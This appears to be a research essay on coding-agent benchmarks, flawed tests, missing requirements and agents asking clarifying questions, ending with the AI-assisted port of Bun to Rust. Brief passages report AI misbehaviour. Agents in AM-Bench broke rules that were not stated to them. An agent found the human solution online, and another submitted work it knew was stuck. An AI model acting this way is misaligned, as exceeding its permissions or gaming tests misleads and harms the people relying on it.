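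The 500 lines also exaggerate the difference in task length. METR's example from stdlib-js, a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half, has a core of a few dozen lines. METR notes that the full change needed a significant amount of additional code, presumably much of it the tests and documentation that the project expects with every new function. If so, the larger changes were large partly because those projects have more project-specific requirements. Reviewers would still have reason to reject longer changes more often, but lines of code would be a poor measure of how long the underlying job takes.

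METR also tried to express the gap in the second study as task length, by estimating how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. This difference doesn't show that the gap widens as tasks get longer. SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, and METR had to extrapolate beyond the data to reach some of these figures.

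### Tests that demand what the task never states

The tests discussed so far were too lenient, but tests can also fail a change that a maintainer would accept. The August–October report, for example, failed its check although it was the one the director needed. This happens easily in SWE-bench because the tests are part of the specification, but the agent sees only the description of the problem.

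OpenAI had tried to remove such cases when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit concentrated on tasks that models failed. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

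In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. A task from the algebra program SymPy, for instance, describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI found miscellaneous flaws in another 5.1%.

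The SymPy maintainers wanted all three faults fixed, so the description left out real requirements. The pylint test required a particular function name that no user needed, so an agent that failed it may still have served users perfectly well. Benchmark scores count both failures as bad code.

Some models pass these tests by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. The projects are public and many AI developers train on them, so a model may have learned in training what the description left out. In its first study, METR had to discard several attempts because the agent had found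 the human solution online. A high score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent can work out an unstated requirement in a project it has never seen.

The audit also matters for METR's March study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption by showing maintainers 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found a much higher rate on the hardest tasks. If the tests wrongly reject more work than METR's small, non-random sample suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

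OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task for the forum software NodeBB asked that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. The tests for another task, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, wrongly required the rule "is not one of" to work exactly like "is one of". They dated from before the project corrected this mistake, so an agent that implemented the rule properly would fail.

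OpenAI came to a similar view in July 2026. By then the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and human engineers then reviewed these tasks separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

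OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit what the tests require, tests that cover too little, and descriptions that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind, where the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. OpenAI had earlier described the second kind as tests that are too wide. The new name places the fault in the description, which seems fairer when the tests check something the project needed.

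Overly lenient tests were the most common fault in the LessWrong audit's sample, but OpenAI's engineers named leniency as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its AI agents in 4.1%. The difference may partly be because OpenAI's filter used failed attempts, among other things, and a test that accepts too much produces few failures. The LessWrong audit also relied on a single AI system's judgment.

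OpenAI blames the flaws on where the tasks come from. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do through long discussions, then write tests for the particular solution they agreed on. A benchmark that copies only the first description and the final tests leaves out the discussion in which they often worked out the requirements.

### Models released in 2026

METR does not appear to have repeated its maintainer study with newer models. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the acceptance rates from the March study and found that a flat line predicted them better than a gentle upward slope, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129. It concluded that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. That conclusion is too strong, because the data cover only five models and METR itself found the trend in its acceptance rates too fragile to rely on.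 Acceptance rates also miss improvements that fall short of acceptance, such as Claude Opus 4's, where attempts moved from failing the tests to failing on code quality. The blog acknowledged that nobody had yet measured the latest models as carefully.

The closest thing to a successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that the maintainers decided would stop them from merging it. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored best, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores are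 lower than recent ones on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark, language models grade part of the work, and the tasks are not public.

Lu and colleagues kept the task descriptions about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because they wanted agents to infer what the maintainer intended. They made the tasks difficult through quality standards instead of size, and found them harder for agents than the tasks in another benchmark that required larger changes. Unstated standards can evidently make a small task harder than a large one.

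One FrontierCode task shows how hard it remains to sort the failures. The task is to add a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in the program. Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a longer message and printed the other lines with the older command. This doesn't change the output today, but it would if someone later sent warnings elsewhere, and the maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge. If "every warning message" covers every line of the message, Opus made an execution error. If it means only that each message should start with the function, the maintainer had an unwritten requirement. FrontierCode records a zero in both cases. Its published results also don't separate solutions that failed for this kind of reason from solutions that didn't work, so they can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

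## What happens when a long task starts with a requirement missing

Other researchers have also compared tasks with and without a stated requirement, as SWE-Gate does, but on tasks with more steps. In some of their experiments, the agent could ask for what was missing.

### Taking facts out of complete instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas an agent has to choose and combine software tools, in TheAgentCompany it does office work for a simulated software firm, and in SWE-Bench Pro it does the code repairs discussed above. The researchers wanted tasks that agents could do with full information, so they kept only the MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once in three attempts.

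For each task, a language model lists pieces of information that someone could leave out. There are four kinds, shown here with the sales report.

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Totals by region, in a spreadsheet |
| Constraint | Thresholds, date ranges, methods | August through October |
| Input | Which file, database or version to use | The invoice database |
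| Context | Jargon, business rules, conventions | The fiscal year starts on 1 February |

The language model also gives each piece two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). In a payroll task, for example, the name of the attendance file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because using the wrong file would ruin the payroll but an agent can look in the folder. The name the user wants for a new file gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because an agent can't find it in any folder.

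The model then rewrites the instructions without one or two of these pieces. The full payroll task asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from the attendance file and a list of salary rates. One rewritten version names both files and asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", but doesn't mention the calculation. Most people could guess what the user wants from the column headings. A language model's estimate of what can be guessed is therefore not enough, so Pu and colleagues tested the rewritten tasks on agents.

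### Sorting the tasks by trial runs

They ran an agent several times on each rewritten task and recorded which checkpoints it had met at the end of each run. The pattern of checkpoints met across the runs determines the task's class. The last column gives the numbers for 233 rewritten tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Class | What happened in the trial runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 146 |
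| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the runs ended differently | 54 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 15 |
| New task | Every run failed in the same way, by doing what the shortened instructions ask | 18 |

Pu and colleagues used a language model to identify the new tasks, then discarded them. In their example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. An agent that returns everyone has followed the shortened instructions correctly. Discarding such tasks makes sense for testing whether agents notice gaps, but it also excludes an important kind of requirements error. If every agent ignored returned goods in the sales director's report, all the results would agree and fit the request, and the task would probably be discarded. In the remaining tasks, the gap tends to cause visible trouble.

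### With and without someone to ask

Pu and colleagues then ran five models on 100 of the MCP-Atlas tasks, with and without a tool for asking the user questions. The user is another language model that has the original instructions and a list of what is missing from the new ones. The agent is told that the task may lack critical information and that it should ask for missing details. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts.

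| Model | Complete instructions | One or two pieces missing | Pieces missing, with a user to ask | Share of runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Elsewhere the paper implies 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro with questions. With either figure, every model succeeded about half as often when a fact or two was removed, and most recovered more than half of that loss by asking questions.

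The size of the first drop depends partly on how the tasks were chosen. The three models that score exactly 100% are the ones whose successes decided which tasks were kept, so they would probably have scored somewhat lower on new attempts, even with complete instructions. The 47% also depends on the mix of tasks, which Pu and colleagues set at 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. With questions, Opus 4.5's completion rate rose from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical tasks, from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones, and from 90% to 100% on the benign ones. A different mix would have produced a different overall figure, and nobody knows the mix in real requests.

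Counting the best of three attempts also overstates how reliable the agents are. If one report in three happens to cover the right months, the task counts as a success, but the director would receive only one report and couldn't tell whether it covered the right months.

Averaged over the five models, success was about 50% with one piece of the instruction removed and 39% with two removed. When the models could ask a user, it was about 71% and 73%, so removing the second piece no longer made a difference. Perhaps an instruction missing two pieces is more obviously incomplete. The two groups contain different tasks, though, so this could also be chance.

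Questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average fell from 91% to 73% when requirements were missing and recovered to 79% when agents could ask questions. Agents there can often find what they need in the existing code. Sonnet 4.5 used the asking tool in 11% of its runs and gained nothing from it, while GPT-5.2 used it in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%. On TheAgentCompany, the average was 66% with complete instructions, 30% with requirements missing, and 37% with questions. Its tasks are hard enough that a good answer from the user often isn't enough to finish them.

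### Questions that don't help

Opus 4.5 recovered to 78% on MCP-Atlas, so 22% of the tasks still failed although the user knew everything that was missing. In about a quarter of its runs it never asked. To see what went wrong in the others, Pu and colleagues had a language model check the runs that contained questions for seven faults:

- badly worded questions, for example several questions packed into one
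- questions about the wrong thing
- too many questions
- too few questions
- questions at the wrong time
- misreading the user's answer
- failing to use the answer

The wording fault was the most common, appearing in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions and 63% of Opus 4.5's, mostly because the agents bundled questions together. This may not matter much, since GPT-5.2 gained 32 points from asking on MCP-Atlas, as much as any model, and a user can answer several questions sent in one message. The faults that rose most in failed runs seem more serious. Over all five models, agents asked too few questions in 26% of the runs with questions, but in 48% of those that failed. They asked about the wrong thing in 41% of the runs with questions and 58% of those that failed.

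Asking too many questions is also a fault, since it uses up the time that the user hoped to save. GPT-5.2 did this in 38% of its runs with questions. Pu and colleagues tested whether agents take the user's time into account by telling Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs and met 64.9% of the checkpoints. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and met 56.0%. Without any questions it met 39.3%. Fewer than half as many questions therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that the model had some idea of which gaps mattered most.

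### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that starts from a wrong guess builds on it, so the missing information should help less the later it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this at the consulting firm PwC with 84 of the same incomplete tasks. They switched off the tool for asking questions and supplied the missing information in a message worded as an afterthought, for example that the result should be in CSV format. The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that the model needed when it had complete instructions from the start. They also ran every task with complete instructions, and with the missing information never supplied.

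Their model of what should happen is a single inequality:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

The value of information (VOI) is how much a message supplying the missing information at time t raises the success rate, compared with no message. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that information. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions and 40% without them, so VOI is 40 percentage points at the start. If six of the agent's first ten actions depended on the missing information, C is 0.6. A message arriving then can add at most 40 × (1 − 0.6) = 16 points, for a success rate of no more than 56%.

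The inequality assumes that the agent can't undo those six actions, but an agent can often redo a table. It is therefore better to think of C as the work that would take too much effort to redo. If C counted every action that depends on the goal, and all of them did, it would be 1 from the first action and the message should be worthless, which doesn't fit the results. Based on the usual structure of such jobs, Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise quickly for a missing goal, because goals affect almost everything an agent does, and more slowly for missing inputs, which affect only the steps that use the data.

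The table gives the measured success rates for goals and inputs on two benchmarks. As before, a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Missing piece | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
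| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as telling it at the start. Waiting until 30% lost three-quarters of the benefit, and waiting until 70% lost all of it. Supplying a missing input helped less to begin with, and its benefit fell more gradually, reaching zero at about the same stage.

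The MCP-Atlas tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so the message at 10% arrived after the first action in nearly every case. The steep fall in the goal row happened within about the first six actions. These results don't show whether a three-month project would also lose most of the benefit by the end of its first month.

Code repairs followed a different pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal that arrived after 90% of the work still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because a nearly finished change to a program is easier to correct than an answer based on the wrong searches. Success varied little with when the goal arrived, but this is partly an artefact. In some of these tasks the model needed only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. The message may also have stood out more than the same words in the original instructions, which could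 explain why some success rates are higher than with complete instructions.

According to the paper's summary, a message after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no message. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, and the evidence from MCP-Atlas is weak. The largest shortfall from a late message on MCP-Atlas is for context, 0.40 against 0.60 with no message, a difference of about one of only five task-model pairs. For inputs it is 0.25 against 0.33, or about two of 28 pairs. The goal result is based on 18 pairs. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made no visible difference for missing goals. After correcting for multiple comparisons, gains were significant only for outcome-critical tasks with a missing goal or constraint, and only when the message came within the first 30% of the task.

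### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%. Judging by the MCP-Atlas figures, that is too late to help much when the goal is missing. One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use data for the fiscal or the calendar first quarter, the question the director's agent should have asked.

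The instructions in these sessions contained the same hint that information might be missing and the same request to ask for it, but Gemini 3 Flash still didn't ask. Pu and colleagues gave the identical hint to the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark, and GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The selection of tasks and the software around the models may account for the difference. Either way, a single figure for how often a model asks is a poor guide to what it will do in another setting, especially in everyday use, where few people add such a hint.

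### Gaps that appear during the work

In the experiments so far, the requirement is missing from the opening instructions, and a careful reader could sometimes notice this before starting. On longer jobs, many questions come up only during the work, such as how to treat a customer that changes region. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, has 300 tasks built around this problem, half of them code repairs and half questions to a database. People planted three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of how short a stop must be to count as quick.

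An agent usually has to start working before it notices a missing requirement. In a test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Contradictions were the easiest to notice from the description alone, since both conflicting statements often appear there.

The agent can question a simulated colleague, which gives the missing fact if the question addresses one of the planted gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues measure precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything. For example, if an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant,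 each uncovering a different one of five gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its combined score is 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Gaps it asked about | Code, all facts given | Code, must ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
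| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The drop looks much worse than in the earlier experiment, but a lot of it arises because a HiL-Bench task is almost impossible to solve unless the agent closes every gap. If an agent has a 0.61 probability of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about 36%, close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved. Even an agent that found 90% of gaps would find all four in only about two-thirds of attempts. The independence assumption is rough. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have solved under 1% of the database tasks. It solved more, so it must have found all the gaps in some tasks and few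 or none in others.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed far fewer missing requirements in coding tasks than in database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without recognizing the gap. The two GPT models missed most of the gaps in both kinds of task. A language model classified more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the GPT models mostly acted on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice, wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

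Models can apparently learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

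### Models from 2026

The results above come from models released between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, and newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In June 2026, the benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Claude Opus 4.7 as the best model, with 27.67% of all tasks solved. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, apparently on the same measure. If so, the best score nearly tripled in a few months, and the best models no longer show the large gap that Trinh and colleagues reported in April.

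Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, and the Qwen experiment shows that training on this kind of task works, though Scale Labs says it lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. The leaderboard doesn't give the new models' scores with all the facts supplied, so we can't tell how much of the gap remains.

A second test of recent models, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), gave less encouraging results. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 on 48 tasks, combining each model with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and memory. Each task has a version with complete instructions and versions where the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. "Constraint" has a narrower meaning here than in LHAW, covering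 what the agent is allowed to do, such as which files it may open or whose approval it needs. Huang and colleagues check separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to these rules, including rules that nobody told it about.

| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
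| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is hard to overlook because the work doesn't get done. When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished piece of work broke a rule. A check on the finished work alone would have found nothing unusual. This result is extreme because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that broke the rules, and few workplaces have so many of them. Still, the agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, so the harness, the software around the model, had a large effect.

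Nobody answered the models' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that one question recovers everything that was missing.

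GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models when something was unclear or missing. Each run had a five-minute limit, so the tasks were short for an agent, regardless of how long they would take a person.

Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three categories. Pu and colleagues had found roughly the opposite. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of tasks when they deleted a fact and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to guess confidently and wrongly, while an obvious gap makes it stop. The results may conflict because the two experiments define ambiguity differently. In AM-Bench, the correct reading is often still among the possible meanings of an ambiguous instruction, so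 a guess can succeed. The agent has almost no chance of guessing correctly when Pu and colleagues replace the code for sky blue with "a specific shade of blue".

### Requirements that nobody has decided

In all of these experiments, somebody already knows the answer. Pu and colleagues start from complete instructions, and if an agent asks about anything outside them, their simulated user for MCP-Atlas says it isn't sure. HiL-Bench accepts a gap only if it has a single unambiguous resolution with exact values. These restrictions make the results easy to score, but they exclude questions that nobody has decided yet. For example, if an agent asks a sales director who may see the regional figures, she might never have thought about it. She might need to talk to the legal department first, or she might give an answer she later regrets. The agent's question would still be useful because it might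 prompt her to decide, but it wouldn't help as quickly or reliably as asking a simulated user that has the answer on file.

The experiments also leave out requirements that are clear but wrong, which give the agent no gap to notice. They mostly leave out priorities among requirements too. Pu and colleagues divide their four kinds of information into 17 subtypes, from file formats to business rules, but none covers which requirement should give way to another. HiL-Bench comes closer by including contradictory requirements. In one code task, the specification requires the agent both to keep and to remove the information in a web link that identifies who referred a visitor, so the agent has to ask which requirement matters more.

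## When the share of requirements errors rises with task length

The experiments above show the effect of a missing requirement on tasks of roughly constant size, but not whether requirements errors make up a larger share as tasks get longer. The answer depends on whether one counts the errors an agent makes, the errors that remain after checking, or the hours that people spend. A simple formula for each shows which assumptions matter, and a few very long AI projects from 2026 provide some data to test them.

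### Errors made

Suppose a one-day task contains, on average, R₁ requirements errors and E₁ execution errors, and that these grow with task length L (in days) as L^a and L^b. The share of requirements errors among all errors made is then

R₁L^a / (R₁L^a + E₁L^b)

The share of requirements errors rises with task length only if a is larger than b. The table starts from one requirements error and nine execution errors on a one-day task and gives the numbers for a 100-day task.

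| a | b | Requirements errors | Execution errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 251 | 900 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 100 | 2,261 | 4% |

Every row has at least a hundred times as many requirements errors as the one-day task, but the share rises in only one row. Longer tasks can fail more often over requirements without the share rising. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of guessing wrongly at each open decision, independently of the others. For a sales report with five open decisions, the chance of at least one wrong guess is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. For a five-year reporting system with 100, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%. The average number of wrong guesses rises by a factor of 20, from 0.1 to 2. If the number of ordinary slips also rises by a factor of 20, the share of requirements errors stays the same.

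The 86.7% figure assumes that the decisions are independent. The average of two wrong guesses per long job requires only that each decision has a 2% chance of going wrong. If wrong guesses cluster, fewer long jobs contain any, but the affected jobs contain more of them on average.

There is some evidence of clustering. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify every mistake in a large set of failed runs. In runs where a single first mistake decided the outcome, the agent never recovered in 69.5% of cases and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. About 43% of the failed runs had no such decisive mistake, and problems built up gradually. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the faults behind failures entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. This may not show that errors are spread unevenly, because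 if a run has three or four evenly spread errors and an analyst traces the failure back to the earliest one, the median position of that error will also be near 18%. A more telling result is that in 72% of the failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

None of these figures separates requirements errors from execution errors, so they don't show whether a is larger than b. Decisions interact, so how to treat a customer who changes region may depend on how the system handles a new fiscal year. Five decisions can form 10 pairs and 100 decisions can form 4,950, so a could well be above 1. But pieces of code also interact, which raises b in the same way. A long task that repeats one operation thousands of times also adds execution errors without adding decisions.

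Length by itself can also make agents forget their instructions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites work on web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, even though the instructions were still available to them. Losing track of a stated objective is an execution error, so here b rises while the number of open decisions stays constant. The web-agent work dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

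How people measure L complicates this further. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's internal code. Some of that extra time must go into learning how the project works and what its maintainers expect. If L is the time a newcomer needs, a task can be long because its requirements are hard to discover.

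### Errors that remain after checking

Now let R and E be the numbers of requirements and execution errors in a finished piece of work, and suppose checks catch a fraction c of the execution errors and none of the requirements errors. The share of requirements errors among those left is

R / (R + (1 − c)E)

With one requirements error and nine execution errors, it changes with the quality of the checks as follows.

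| Fraction of execution errors caught | Errors left | Share that are requirements errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 92% |

The agent made no new requirements error between the first row and the last, but its work improved so much that the existing one made up most of what was still wrong. Misdirected answers to the Erdős problems similarly went from 27% of the failures to all of the remaining ones once the graders had removed the flawed proofs.

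The formula assumes that checks catch no requirements errors. That is true of a script that compares a report with its specification, but a maintainer who reads the code, or the director herself, will catch some. If the checks also catch half of the requirements errors, the 53% becomes 36%. The formula also assumes that someone repairs every error the checks catch without causing new ones, which is optimistic for large programs.

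The formula doesn't include L, so the share can rise with length only if requirements errors make up a growing share of the errors made, or if checks catch a larger fraction on longer tasks. It seems just as plausible that checks catch a smaller fraction, because a large system is harder to test than a small one. If c fell from 0.9 on a short task to 0.5 on a long one, the share would fall from 53% to 18%. But people who hand an agent months of work have a good reason to build excellent checks first.

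### Human time

Let r be the share of the work that a person without AI would spend on requirements, and s the factor by which AI reduces the human time needed for everything else. The new share of human time is

r / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of which go into working out what the director needs. If an agent does the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 9 hours. The director and the developer still spend 10 hours on requirements, so the requirements share rises from 10% to 53% (10 of 19 hours). This matches the result for surviving errors because catching 90% of the execution errors also leaves a tenth of them.

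The weakest assumption is that people keep nearly all the time the agent saves them on building. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, based on 1,110 written survey responses from Google engineers. According to that report, people spend the time they save writing code on auditing it. The same passage says the bottleneck is now knowing what to write and verifying that it is correct, and only the first of those is requirements work. If checking the agent's work takes 20 hours in the example above, requirements work makes up 10 of the 39 hours, or 26%. Survey answers also aren't timings, so they can't supply a value for s.

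Agents may speed up requirements work too, for example by drafting questions or building a quick prototype for the director to react to. If that halved the 10 hours, the share would be 36% without the extra checking.

An agent's success rate is not enough to determine s. METR (2026), a January 2026 note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, explains that this would require knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, which takes much richer data, such as screen recordings. An AI that needs half as many interventions may also fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. The formula again has no L, so the share of human time rises with task length only if r or s is larger for longer jobs.

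### The port of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the result. But he gives specific numbers and lists the mistakes.

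The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and 11 days after the start Sumner merged a version that passed every test on six platforms. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

Nearly all the requirements for porting Bun from Zig to Rust existed before Sumner started. Agents translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into Rust, and reviewing agents compared the new code with the old. Bun's tests make about 1.39 million separate checks on one platform. They are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls a crucial enabling factor. Sumner also talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig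 patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide.

By Sumner's account, that left only two big questions, and he answered both himself. He chose to port everything at once instead of piece by piece, and he wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation so that his team could still maintain it. He had already made the larger decision to leave Zig, after considering C++, a stricter style guide, and continuing to fix memory bugs one at a time.

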